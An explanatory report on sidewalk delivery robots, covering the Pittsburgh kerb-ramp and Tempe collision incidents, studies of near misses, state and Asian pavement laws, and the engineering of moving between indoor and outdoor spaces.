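Starship began trials in European cities in 2016 and moved onto American campuses in 2019. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that Northern Arizona University became the second American campus to have the robots, receiving 30 in March 2019. Campuses have many footpaths and many young customers who are used to ordering by phone. Each also has a single main landowner, so a company can agree most of its routes with one institution. The pandemic then raised demand for contactless delivery. Starship's worldwide total rose from 500,000 deliveries at the start of the 2020 academic year to 3 million by February 2022.

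Kiwibot, a smaller competitor that began around the University of California's Berkeley campus, also ran robots on city pavements in Pittsburgh from July to December 2021, in a pilot organised by the city's transport department. Residents who knew little about the robots made up their own explanations of what the machines were for. People who do not know what a robot is for will also find it hard to predict where it will go next.

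The arrangement between a company and a university affects what the public learns about accidents. 404 Media's *Student should have a healthy looking BMI* reported that campus police had instructions to notify Starship at once of any safety incident, and that the company asked to "lead" the investigation. Starship has a practical reason to lead, since it holds the video and the robot's data, but this leaves the company investigating its own robot. Outside evidence comes mostly from police reports, court papers and public complaints.

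The campus period has since begun to end. *Starship delivery robots leave campuses for cities* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Starship was withdrawing 1,200 robots from American campuses to deliver groceries in cities.

### A blocked kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

In October 2019, Starship was testing robots at the University of Pittsburgh. One stopped on a kerb ramp, the short slope that joins a pavement to a crossing, on the busy four-lane Forbes Avenue. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing towards it behind a crowd that blocked her view.

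*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) gives her account. The robot was about three inches from the edge of the road, and the walk signal was ending. She had to choose quickly between going back across the whole street and trying to get past. She drove up the sloping side of the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck. In an essay for CityLab (2019), she wrote that she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green.

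Starship paused the tests and apologised. Its spokesman blamed a mapping problem and said that the robots should wait behind the ramp, according to Pittsburgh City Paper. A day later, after watching the robot's video, the company issued a new statement without the apology. *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*, in The Pitt News, quotes the company as saying that the video showed Ackerman travelling "past the robot without stopping". Ackerman replied that how long she took was irrelevant because the robot should not have been there.

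The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. Starship said that she got past, which she had never denied. It did not dispute where the robot was standing, and it changed its map to leave more room at that junction. Moss reported in *Food robot testing has resumed* that tests restarted on the Friday of the same week, with people supervising the robots again.

A count of collisions would not include this incident because the robot touched nobody. It was also standing still, which is what a protective stop is meant to achieve. A stationary machine is usually safe in a factory, but on a kerb ramp it can block a wheelchair user's way out of the traffic.

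A corrected map removes the hazard at one junction, and Starship said it would review other junctions on campus. A general rule against waiting on ramps would cover more places. But neither measure helps if a fault or a lost connection stops the robot halfway up a ramp, because someone then has to move it before the light changes.

Other disabled people had trouble with robots that were behaving normally. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that she had followed a robot along a pavement without being able to pass it. Girma (2020) described meeting one while walking with her guide dog. She had hoped it would detect her and move away, but it stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. A robot that stops for every pedestrian leaves the pedestrian to find a way round, which is hardest for someone who cannot see the robot or cannot step off the kerb.

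Starship said that it had tested its robots with the help of disability organisations, including Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute for the Blind. The testing may well have improved the robots, but one still waited on the ramp on Forbes Avenue. Ackerman described waiting on ramps as the robots' usual behaviour, not a fault at one junction.

### A robot that reversed in Tempe

On the morning of 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez was working as a parking attendant at a garage on Arizona State University's Tempe campus. Van Buhler (2023), the campus police officer who responded, wrote a report that includes an analyst's description of video from two cameras. It gives the following sequence:

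1. A Starship robot heading west along the pavement stopped near the garage entrance. It went forward about 4 feet (1.2 m), then abruptly stopped and reversed to where it had been. A vehicle was trying to enter the garage.
2. The robot stood still while a pedestrian walked past in front of it.
3. It set off west again. Perez let it pass and started to cross behind it.
4. When she was almost directly behind the robot, it reversed and hit her. It kept reversing as she fell onto her back.
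5. It moved forward several feet, then reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. The analyst wrote that it stopped before striking her again.
6. It left westwards, starting and stopping, and a vehicle entering the garage almost hit it.

Several news reports, including The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes* (2024), say the robot hit her twice. The officer's wording allows that reading, but the analyst's clearer account of the video points to a single impact.

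Perez had pain in her lower back, a cut about 4 inches long on her left arm and difficulty walking. She declined an ambulance, and a colleague offered to take her to the campus medical centre. A Starship employee asked the police for her details so that he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes" for discounts on deliveries. The police recorded no crime.

Starship later told 404 Media that the robot made contact "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle" (*Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, 2024). The police report casts doubt on the claim about a vehicle. In it, Van Buhler wrote that no vehicle was trying to enter the garage when the robot "changed direction the second time when it struck Perez". 404 Media took this to mean the reversal after Perez fell. But the robot had already reversed once for a vehicle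 before she walked behind it, so the second time was probably the reversal that knocked her down. If so, the officer saw no vehicle entering the garage that would explain that reversal.

The robot may have detected a vehicle outside the cameras' view or mistaken something else for one, or a remote operator may have driven it backwards. The robot's data on speed, detections and commands could show which happened. Starship told the police that footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) says that the company provided the footage, but the released police report records only the offer. Starship can retrieve some movement data. In a theft case that 404 Media also described, the company gave police evidence that a stolen robot had moved vertically, and police said that students had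 taken it into a lift.

The low speed also offers limited protection, because most of the energy in such an accident comes from the fall. A 65 kg person whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 510 joules, while an empty Starship robot at full speed carries about 60 joules of kinetic energy. A nudge to the lower leg can therefore cause a serious injury, particularly to an older person who has no time to brace.

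If Starship's explanation is right, the robot moved into a person to avoid a car. Under ISO 12100, designers should check for this kind of new hazard. One remedy is to give reversing its own safety function, so that the robot cannot start backwards until its rear sensors detect a clear space. A warning sound would help too, but only if it came early enough for someone to step away.

Perez sued Starship in Maricopa County Superior Court, and local media reported the case in July 2026. She claims negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), she alleges that the software and sensors were defective and that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground. She also names an unidentified remote operator, alleging that the operator either failed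 to intervene or steered the robot into her. Her lawyers told KYMA that she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment.

*Can You Believe It?* (Carey, 2026) reports that Starship blames the harm on her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, and argues that she has to prove any breach of duty. The video gives some support to her account of the collision, as it shows her waiting for the robot to pass before crossing. It cannot show how much of her present condition dates from that morning, which is a medical question.

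That month, in a case about a Toyota without a lane departure warning, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) ruled that a claimant must prove both that a product was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. For her product claim, Perez would therefore need to show what was wrong with the robot as well as what it did to her, and Starship holds most of the evidence for that.

### Counting close encounters

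Gehrke and colleagues filmed ten shared paths at Northern Arizona University for five days to measure how often robots and people get in each other's way, which cannot be learned from individual incidents. They used post-encroachment time, a measure from road traffic research, which is the time between one traveller leaving a point on the path and the other reaching it. A short time means a near miss, and zero means both were there at once.

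The team graded each encounter as dangerous, moderate or not a conflict, and counted any gap under 1.5 seconds as dangerous. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?* reports 12 gaps of zero seconds, which it describes as collisions. It does not mention any injuries or give the total number of encounters needed to work out a rate.

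Twelve contacts in five days is still a high number for ten places on one campus. If that week was typical, there would be about 360 contacts over 30 teaching weeks. Most of the twelve were probably light bumps that nobody reported. A company's count of reported accidents can therefore be accurate and still omit most contacts between its robots and the public.

The researchers then used ordered logit regression, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to find what made an encounter more severe. Severity tended to rise when the robot crossed a person's path, and the person was often the one who swerved or stopped. The more serious conflicts also included robots overtaking pedestrians. Moderate and dangerous encounters clustered where narrow paths met and nothing marked out space for people. The university therefore advises sending robots along wide pavements, parallel to the people walking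 there, and avoiding busy crossings.

That advice is sound, but the 1.5-second threshold needs care. People on a crowded path often pass within 2 metres of each other without danger, and the measure does not account for a robot's weight or speed. A fair test would also measure encounters between two pedestrians at the same sites. The method would also have missed the Pittsburgh incident, because the robot did not leave the ramp before Ackerman reached it and there was no time gap to measure.

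Gehrke and colleagues also surveyed people on campus, using clips of a walker or cyclist dodging an oncoming robot. Pedestrians were generally more comfortable than cyclists about sharing paths with robots. People who often ordered robot deliveries were more comfortable dodging a robot, and people who had previously changed their route because of robots were less comfortable. The respondents were a convenience sample from a university where robots had been running since 2019. Their answers may not apply to city streets, where far fewer passers-by are customers.

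Fieldwork in a business district suggests that the setting matters a lot. *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, a 2026 study of delivery robots in public space, describes hurried pedestrians who were looking down at their phones, stopped abruptly and nearly collided with knee-high robots. Some shopkeepers stopped accepting robot orders at the busiest times. Crowding depends on the hour as well as the place, so these shopkeepers were in effect narrowing the robots' operational design domain themselves.

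### State laws on delivery devices

In 2017, American states began to pass laws that allowed "personal delivery devices" on pavements. The first, Virginia's, covered robots weighing up to 50 lb (23 kg) and travelling at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (Kingson, 2021) reports that ten states and Washington, D.C., had such laws by March 2021. A Starship executive told Kingson that the company did business only in those places because it did not want to "just show up and start operating". But its robots had been on Forbes Avenue a year before Pennsylvania passed its law.

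The limits grew as larger companies became interested. Amazon and FedEx, which were testing delivery robots, promoted model bills in several states. Pennsylvania's law, passed in 2020, allows robots of up to 550 lb (250 kg) at 12 mph (19 km/h) and classes them as pedestrians. At those limits, a robot has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 16 times as much as one at Virginia's original limits. With the braking and reaction time from the earlier base case, it would need almost 9 metres to stop.

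Pedestrian status lets a robot use the pavement, but a separate duty to yield is needed to settle who gives way when a robot meets a person. Perez's complaint accuses Starship of breaking such a duty. Arizona also requires an agent who monitors the device and can take physical control of it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix. Operators must carry insurance too. A lawyer told KYMA that the amount was at least $100,000 for each robot, while Carey gives $10,000.

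| Harm | Rules that could help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A robot strikes someone | Limits on weight and speed; duty to yield | Whether the robot can detect a small child, including one under its wheels |
| Someone falls after a bump | Duty to yield; insurance | A slow robot can still knock a person over, and insurance pays only afterwards |
| A blocked ramp traps someone in the road | Duty to yield, if it covers obstruction | A robot that has stopped may appear to be yielding |
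| A robot changes direction without warning | Human monitoring | The monitor may not react in time |

The last row applies to Tempe. If a robot reverses at 1 metre per second towards someone a metre behind it, the monitor has one second to stop it. An attentive person takes about that long to react, even without network delay, and a monitor with several robots may be watching another one. Monitoring could more plausibly have prevented the third reversal, when Perez was already on the ground.

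These laws also have gaps. The K5 in Palo Alto patrolled private property and made no deliveries, so a law on delivery devices on public pavements would not have applied to it. Gehrke and colleagues wrote in 2022 that few state or city codes regulated features such as brakes and lights, or how robots should yield. A company can meet limits on weight and speed, employ a monitor and buy insurance without testing whether its robot keeps off kerb ramps or checks behind itself before reversing.

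Some cities tried to fill that gap. San Francisco banned pavement robots in 2017 but later allowed a test of Serve, then part of the delivery company Postmates. The National Association of City Transportation Officials, which represents city transport departments, argued that cities should severely restrict or ban the robots. It feared that large numbers of them would make walking difficult and unpleasant.

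Pennsylvania's legislature took the opposite course, although it knew about the Pittsburgh incident. At a hearing on the bill, a representative cited Ackerman's experience and asked how the robots would affect disabled people. The answer was that the state hoped local authorities would ask companies for plans to keep accessible routes clear. But as Bennett and colleagues point out, cities could not override state law if those plans were inadequate.

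## Crossing between indoors and outdoors

Many delivery fleets avoid doorways. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of robot navigation, reproduces a document in which Serve says its robots wait outside a restaurant for staff to load them, then meet the customer at the kerb. In February 2021, South Korean delivery robots could reach only the front of a building or its ground floor, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Majestic 'Robot Food Delivery Worker'*. Several companies have since combined outdoor and indoor routes into one trip.

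A robot that tests well both indoors and outdoors may still be unsafe when it crosses between them. An indoor test usually begins with the right map loaded, dry wheels and cameras adjusted to the lighting. A robot coming in from the rain may have wet wheels and cameras still set for daylight, and it may lose its satellite signal before it has found its place on the indoor map. These changes all happen within a few metres, where people can step out from behind a door.

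### Positioning on each side of the door

Indoors, a robot usually finds its position by matching laser scans or camera images to a stored map. Outdoors, it can also use satellites, but buildings block some of their signals and reflect others. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a vehicle that gets its starting position from satellites where reception is clear, then matches laser scans to a 3D map with geographic coordinates. Such a map could extend indoors, so that a robot could use the same coordinates on both sides of a door.

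In *Bridging the Indoor-Outdoor Gap*, Schwarzbach (2026) examined how signals change at the gate of an industrial hall in Torgau, Germany. The receiver picked up 25 to 30 satellites outdoors, 12 to 20 beside the open gate, a handful a few metres inside and almost none further in. Ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distance to fixed devices, had better coverage indoors, with all ten devices in range compared with about five outdoors. Its distance errors were below 1 metre indoors, 1.6 metres around the gate and 3.7 metres outdoors for 95% of measurements.

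Schwarzbach concludes that satellite and indoor radio positioning both get worse at the gate. His data support this for the number and placement of the signal sources, but less so for the individual measurements. The largest Wi-Fi and Bluetooth errors were smaller around the gate than on either side. He measured only at fixed points, so the study does not show how well positioning would work on a moving robot.

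In *Relatively Lazy*, Congram and Barfoot (2021) drove a large wheeled robot ten times along a 350-metre route that included 120 metres inside a dome. The robot compared its camera images with those from an earlier, human-driven run, and used satellite positioning where it was available. After leaving the dome, it typically drove about 30 metres before it regained a satellite fix. A Starship robot at full speed would take 17 seconds to cover that distance.

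The robot had only a few centimetres to spare at the dome's entrance. Its sideways error there was 2 centimetres or less in daylight and reached 8 centimetres after dark. Tracking its motion by camera alone at night would have produced an error of about 2.4 metres over the 100-metre approach, enough to miss the entrance. On the tenth run, the headlights failed shortly after the robot left the dome, while it still had no satellite fix. The failure was safe because the software stopped the robot when its estimated position uncertainty rose above the permitted limit.

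### Leaving a map and returning to it

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LP-LIL*, developed a method for robots that leave their stored map and later return to it. It uses lidar and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The software works as follows:

1. At start-up, it builds a small map from the first scans and searches the stored map for the same arrangement of corners.
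2. On the map, it predicts the robot's motion from the inertial sensor and corrects the prediction by matching lidar points to flat surfaces.
3. It checks each scan for low overlap with the map, too few matched points, or matches that leave the position uncertain in some direction.
4. If a problem persists, it stops using the map and tracks the robot by matching each scan to recent ones. Small errors then add up.
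5. When at least 80% of sampled scan points again lie near mapped points and the map there is dense enough, it looks for matching pairs of corners around the predicted position. The search area grows with the distance travelled off the map.
6. It accepts a match only if more than 60% of sampled points lie within 0.5 metres of the map, the average distance is below 0.25 metres, and three successive corrections agree to within 0.5 metres and about 6 degrees.
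7. It converts the robot's position, speed and uncertainty to the map's coordinates and returns to step 2.

The correction in step 2 rests on one formula:

r = u·(Rq + p) + d

Here q is a lidar point measured from the robot, R and p are the robot's estimated orientation and position, and u and d define a flat surface in the map. The result, r, is the distance between the point and the surface. The software looks for the orientation and position that keep these distances small without moving too far from the inertial prediction.

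Niu and colleagues recorded 12 drives through multi-storey car parks, around buildings and along urban roads, then replayed the data on a desktop computer. The table gives the range of average position errors (root mean square) for four methods.

| Method | On six fully mapped routes | After long trips off the map |
|---|---|---|
| LP-LIL | 5–12 cm | 2–5 cm |
| The same map matching without the checks | 5–12 cm | More than 1,500 km |
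| Separate map matching, with its result fed into the tracking | 8–19 cm | 22–48 m |
| Local search around the predicted position | 13 cm–18 m | 9–49 m |

Two of the alternatives were accurate to within 20 centimetres on every mapped route but failed badly after a gap in the map, so their accuracy on mapped routes did not predict how they would handle the crossing. An error of 22 metres is more dangerous than one of 1,500 kilometres because it is harder to catch and could place the robot at the next entrance along the street.

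LP-LIL recovered after all 13 departures from the map, but with so few trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in five. The researchers compared it with their own versions of other methods because they could not find reliable open-source ones. On one route, they lowered the switching threshold from 60% to 50% so that the robot could switch earlier at a map edge covered in low plants. An operator might have to make similar adjustments for each entrance. Without a starting estimate, LP-LIL found the robot's position in 95.5% of 11,803 attempts.

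A doorway may also require more precision than step 6 guarantees. A robot 57 cm wide has about 16 cm to spare on each side of a 90 cm opening, while the acceptance test allows successive corrections to differ by half a metre. The robot should therefore detect the door frame with its own sensors and use it to steer.

### When a wrong position looks right

A robot gets no warning when it matches its surroundings to the wrong place on a map, whereas it can stop if it finds no match. The software judges a match by how well the scan fits the map, and a scan of one lobby may closely fit the map of an identical lobby next door. The software then estimates little uncertainty in the robot's position, and the robot continues at normal speed.

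*Diffusion Based Robust LiDAR Place Recognition* (2025) describes a building with symmetrical rooms where the method assigned most of the probability to two wrong rooms. Cameras can cause the same problem. In a test in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026), window blinds had moved since the mapping run, and a simple image search repeatedly chose a similar-looking place elsewhere on the map. A version that also used the robot's earlier positions stayed close to the true position. This only works if the earlier positions are right, and they are least certain after a long gap outdoors.

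*S-Graphs 2.0* (2025) describes mapping software that compares each scan only with others from the same floor, to avoid confusing floors that look alike. It suspends the comparison on stairs, where the lidar may pick up parts of two floors. A robot can also mistake its floor without taking a lift. On a sloping site, the street door may open onto the ground floor and the car park door onto the basement, so a robot that mistakes one door for the other will load the wrong floor map.

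Height can be harder to estimate than horizontal position. On a flight in and out of a building, the system in *GLIO2* (2026) had an average error of 0.64 metres, and height contributed most to it. In *Differential Barometric Altimetry for Submeter Vertical Localization and Floor Recognition Indoors*, Zhang and Schwertfeger (2026) tested a two-sensor version of the air-pressure check used on lift rides. One sensor travels with the robot and the other stays at a known height. The software converts each pressure to a height, subtracts one from the other and picks the nearest floor. Changes in the weather affect both sensors, so the subtraction largely cancels them out.

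In a four-storey stairwell and a lift, this method had an average error of 0.29 metres and identified every floor correctly. The researchers carried the equipment by hand in one building, so they did not test a robot coming in from the street. Ventilation can keep indoor air at a slightly different pressure from outdoor air, which the software would wrongly convert into a difference in height. The robot should therefore repeat the check once it is inside, using an indoor reference sensor.

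### Light, weather and surfaces

Until its exposure adjusts, a camera produces images that are too dark when a robot enters a lobby from daylight and too bright when it leaves. This matters most for robots that depend on cameras, such as those of the South Korean company Neubility. It uses several cameras to locate its robots without GPS or lidar, according to KED Global's *Neubility, Samsung C&T offer robot delivery service* (2025). The robots don't have to wait for a satellite fix, but they are more sensitive to light. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its beams can pass through clean glass, which is common at entrances, and reflect off rain and snow.

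Steps and kerbs are another hazard, because a sensor designed to detect obstacles may not detect a drop in the ground. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) tested a 20 kg robot on and around a university campus in Munich. People had to take control 49 times in 6.7 km.

| Area | Distance | Takeovers | Takeovers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 0.96 km | 2 | 2.1 |
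| Campus | 3.75 km | 20 | 5.3 |
| Pavements | 2.02 km | 27 | 13.4 |

Samavi and colleagues attributed the high rate on pavements to the robot's inability to detect downward steps, which sometimes led it to try to drive off the pavement. The same fault would be dangerous at the top of an entrance staircase. The team did not count crossings between the areas separately, so the indoor figure does not show how the robot would perform when leaving a building.

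A robot needs more distance to stop when it is going down a ramp. Smart City Korea (2024) lists three outdoor delivery robots with maximum slopes of 10 to 15 degrees, well above the roughly 5 degrees of a common wheelchair ramp, but being able to climb a slope does not show that a robot can stop on the way down. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier base case, a robot going down a 5-degree ramp at 6 km/h needs about 1.7 metres to stop, compared with 1.2 metres on the level.

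Rain affects a robot's grip long after it has gone indoors, because its wheels carry water onto polished floors. In 2019, *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, a review of a competition for household robots, listed wet floors, steps and rough carpets among the problems that developers had yet to address. iF Design's *GAEMI-1* (2024) describes an outdoor robot from the South Korean company Robotis as reliable in rain and snow because of its IPX4 rating, but that rating means only that the casing resists splashing water. It does not cover grip or sensing.

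The draft IEC standard for cargo robots covers some of these hazards. It lists automatic entrance doors among the features that can define an operational design domain, and it has a clause on sensing the travel surface. But its section on braking performance has a heading for a "dry stop" and none for a wet one, so a building owner should ask for a braking test with wet wheels on the building's own floor.

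### Doors and safe speed

An automatic door opens when it detects movement, but its sensor may miss a low robot, so several companies connect the robot directly to the door. In a Hyundai pilot, the robot wirelessly opened the shared entrance of an apartment building and then called the lift, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Advances Autonomous Delivery Robot Pilot Project*. A signal that the door is open does not show that the way is clear, so the robot must also check with its own sensors.

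Some robots open ordinary doors with an arm. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises a field study by Schulze and colleagues, whose wheeled robot opened doors and rode lifts. It completed 88.6% of 79 trips in a care home for older people and 80% of 40 trips in a university office building. Across both sites, about one trip in seven failed, although not always at a door. Revolving doors are worse because a robot that stops inside one can trap the people behind it, so the fleet manager should send robots to another entrance.

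At any door, the robot needs to be slow enough to stop for someone it detects late. If that person keeps walking towards it, the robot's speed must satisfy:

vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a) ≤ s

The first two terms are the stopping distance, with the same symbols as before. The third term is the distance the person covers at walking speed w while the robot stops, and s is the distance at which the robot first detects the person. The table uses a reaction time of 0.3 s and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. It assumes a deceleration of 2 m/s² with dry wheels and an illustrative friction coefficient of 0.15 with wet wheels.

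| Distance at first detection | Top safe speed, dry wheels | Top safe speed, wet wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.9 km/h | 1.5 km/h |
| 2 m | 4.4 km/h | 3.6 km/h |
| 3 m | 6.4 km/h | 5.3 km/h |

The three robots listed by Smart City Korea have top speeds of 5.7, 7.2 and 9 km/h. With wet wheels, none could safely travel at its top speed, even if it detected a person 3 metres away. At a solid door that hides people until the last metre, the robot must move very slowly. It should slow down before the threshold, while its wheels are still on rougher ground. A glass panel in the door or a sensor inside the lobby would allow a higher speed, because either could reveal people earlier.

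### Deployments on both sides of the door

The South Korean internet company Naver opened a headquarters called 1784 in 2022 and designed it for robots. About 100 robots there connect to its fleet manager, according to Naver (2026). Naver Labs, the company's research arm, explains that the fleet manager locates the robots using a digital twin, a detailed digital model of the building, and links to the door controls. *Naver's "Rookie," the Robot That Traveled 1,784 Miles* (Lee, 2026) reports that employees had used the delivery robot, Rookie, about 80,000 times in four years, or roughly 55 times a day. Rookie uses a lift reserved for robots.

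This record is long but covers mainly indoor trips. Naver's *The Design Story of Rookie, Our Service Robot* (2023) describes Rookie as driving indoors, so the 80,000 uses are not evidence about crossing from the street. Naver paused the service in July and August 2026 to prepare for a new model, Rookie 2. The current robot depends on the cloud for control, whereas Rookie 2 will work out its position on board. Naver wants the change to make the robots easier to use in ordinary buildings, and it could also help at entrances, where a robot may lose its network connection.

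In July 2026, Naver supplied Rookie to Tokyo Midtown Yaesu, a large mixed-use building. Naver adapted the software to recognise glass walls and escalators, and connected it to the building's automatic doors and existing lifts. Lee does not say whether there were any collisions or human interventions at either site.

The Raemian Leaders One apartment complex in Seoul is closer to the example trip. Neubility's robots began delivering to its ground-floor entrances in June 2024 and went indoors from that December, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Newbility "Food Ordered from Commercial Spaces Delivered to Apartment Doors by Robot"*. A year later, the delivery app Yogiyo launched a commercial service there that links the robots to the main entrances and lifts. In the Asia Business Daily's *Yogiyo and Neubility Expand Robot Delivery Service*, Yogiyo cites stable driving data from its earlier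 outdoor services. Those data could be evidence for the outdoor part of the trip but not for the entrance, which the earlier services did not include.

Other sites have simplified the crossing. Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robot* reports that Konkuk University in Seoul deployed 15 robots in 2021 with a dedicated indoor and outdoor path. A fixed path limits how many doors the operator has to test. The Asia Business Daily's *Ordering Coffee from Apartment Bench, Robot Delivers It* describes separate robots that Robotis has built for outdoor and indoor work. Neither robot would have to cross if a person or machine could transfer the goods between them at the entrance.

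Singapore is testing robots from several companies in the Punggol Digital District. An exemption order for autonomous vehicles in the district took effect in August 2025. JTC, the government agency that develops the district, says operators can try different uses on its public paths without applying for separate exemptions if they meet safety conditions. JTC had already connected a delivery robot to the lifts and security gates of another building, as Hirdaramani (2024) reported in *What delivery robots in Singapore can tell us about the future*.

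The Punggol robots also have to cross roads between buildings. In September 2026, Singapore's Land Transport Authority invited bids for radio antennas on four traffic lights, with an option for up to 20, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局拟为榜鹅交通灯增设天线* (2026). An antenna will detect an official tag on a waiting robot and request a green signal, so the robot won't need to press the pedestrian button. The robot will still have to check that the traffic has stopped.

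Research groups have also completed trips across several buildings. *Hierarchical Building-Floo-Room Framework for Privacy-Preserving Autonomous Delivery in Large-Scale Buildings* (2026) describes a robot that collects parcels at a depot, passes through access controls, takes lifts and opens its locker at the right room. The paper reports collision-free driving in corridors and consistent positioning after floor changes. To judge how well the robot handles entrances, a building owner would also need to know how many times it attempted each door and how many times a person had to help.

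### Entering building B

On the example trip, the robot reaches building B in the rain. It should stop at a waiting point beside the entrance, away from the ramp and from people coming out. Before entering, it should confirm the following conditions.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent position estimates agree, and the robot detects the door frame where it expects it | Stay outside and ask the remote operator to identify the entrance |
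| The indoor map matches this building and this entrance level | Do not enter or try another map by guesswork |
| Cameras and lidar are clean and working in the current light | Wait for the cameras to adjust; if that does not help, request cleaning or return |
| The door reports that it is open, and the robot's own sensors agree | Repeat the request, then use another approved entrance or call staff |
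| The doorway is clear, with enough free space beyond it for the whole robot | Let people out first and keep waiting |
| The floor, the wheels and the planned speed allow a safe stop | Slow down, or stay outside if the floor is too slippery |
| The robot can still reach the fleet manager and the door controls | Wait outside until the connection returns |
| Building B has no fire alarm or evacuation in progress | Move away from the exit and keep the route clear |

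The robot should recheck its position just inside the door, before it speeds up. If the scan does not fit the indoor map, the robot should move slowly to a clear spot that it can detect directly and wait there for help.

A fault halfway through the door is harder to handle. Stopping at once protects anyone in front of the robot but blocks the entrance, and the door may close on the robot. If its sensors still work, the robot should finish crossing into the space it has already checked. It should back out only if its rear sensors show that nobody is behind it. If it cannot tell which way is clear, it should stay still while the door controls hold the door open. Someone at building B then has to move it, so before the first delivery the fleet operator should arrange who will do this and show them how.

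## Licences to use the pavement in South Korea and Japan

A robot that travels between buildings needs a legal right to use the pavement. South Korea and Japan both created such a right in 2023. South Korean law treats a robot as a pedestrian once it has passed a safety certification. Japan limits the robot's size and speed, allowing it only walking pace, and requires the company using it to notify the authorities in advance.

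### From trials to certificates in South Korea

South Korean companies first ran pavement robots under the "regulatory sandbox", a scheme of temporary exemptions for products that existing law does not allow. Robotis obtained the robot industry's first exemption from road traffic law in 2019, according to *ROBOTIS, first in Korea to obtain safety certification for outdoor mobile robots* (Kim, 2024). The government originally required an employee to accompany each robot. It agreed to drop that condition in July 2022, according to Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*.

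*Self-driving delivery robot service* (smartcity.go.kr, 2022) describes an exemption for the robot maker Mobinn that involved four authorities, namely the land ministry, the interior ministry, the police and the privacy regulator. The South Korean government approved the exemption in August 2022, and the service began more than six months later.

An amendment to the Intelligent Robots Act created the permanent system. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that the National Assembly received the bill in August 2022 and adopted it in May 2023. It took effect on 17 November 2023. Another member considered lift rides when setting the robot's weight limit in a separate bill, according to ETNews' *Proposed amendments to Road Traffic Act and Intelligent Robot Act*. The permanent system allows robots of up to 500 kg, the weight of six or seven lift passengers, so a robot can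 be legal on the pavement but too heavy to share a lift.

### What the law allows

In South Korea, a certified robot may use the pavement but must obey the rules for pedestrians, so it may not jaywalk or cross on a red light. Its operator must carry insurance. Shin and Jeong, in *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*, give the limits for certification as 500 kg and 15 km/h. The certification consultancy GCA Korea adds a maximum width of 80 cm and says the speed limit falls from 15 to 5 km/h as weight rises. It also says an operator may be fined 30,000 won (about 20 US dollars) if its robot jaywalks or breaks safety rules. A fine that small would hardly influence a company's choice of route, so the threat of losing the certificate probably matters more.

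The sliding speed limit greatly affects how hard a robot can hit someone. The stopping distances below use the earlier base case.

| Robot | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg at 15 km/h | 870 joules | 5.6 m |
| 500 kg at 5 km/h | 480 joules | 0.9 m |
| 500 kg at 15 km/h, if the limit did not fall with weight | 4,300 joules | 5.6 m |

The heavy robot at 5 km/h carries less energy than the light one at 15 km/h and stops much sooner. Its weight still makes it more dangerous to anyone it pins or rolls over.

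One of the thresholds, 100 kg, has become a design target. Ko (2026), in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, reports that Woowa cut the weight of its new Dilly by 8%, to below 100 kg, and that the robot's top speed is 15 km/h. Lighter robots are generally safer, but a company that removes a few kilograms so that its robot can go faster may make it hit harder. An 8% cut in weight reduces the robot's kinetic energy by only 8%, whereas raising its speed from 10 to 15 km/h more than doubles it.

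### The sixteen tests

KIRIA, the institute that assesses robots for lifts, also examines each type of outdoor robot on 16 items. Accounts of the certification name about ten of them, some of which may overlap:

- speed control
- emergency stop
- obstacle detection and avoidance
- crossing the road at a pedestrian crossing
- staying within the permitted operating zone
- control devices
- stability while moving
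- remote operation
- response to a lost communication link
- security

Six of these come from Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. GCA Korea adds stability and remote operation, and Asia Economy's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site* adds security. Lim (2024), in *Delivery 'quickly' despite hill obstacles‥'Certified robot' on the street*, mentions the communication test and gives two of the pass conditions. The robot must keep a constant speed and not fall over on a slope.

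A ministry notice sets out the procedures and standards. TÜV Rheinland's *Notification of "Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification"* identifies it as No. 2025-021. A building owner or city that relies on a certificate should ask the maker for the test results. For obstacle detection, the useful details are the robot's speed, whether the ground was wet, and the size and height of the test object, since a robot that stops for an adult-sized dummy may still miss a toddler's foot.

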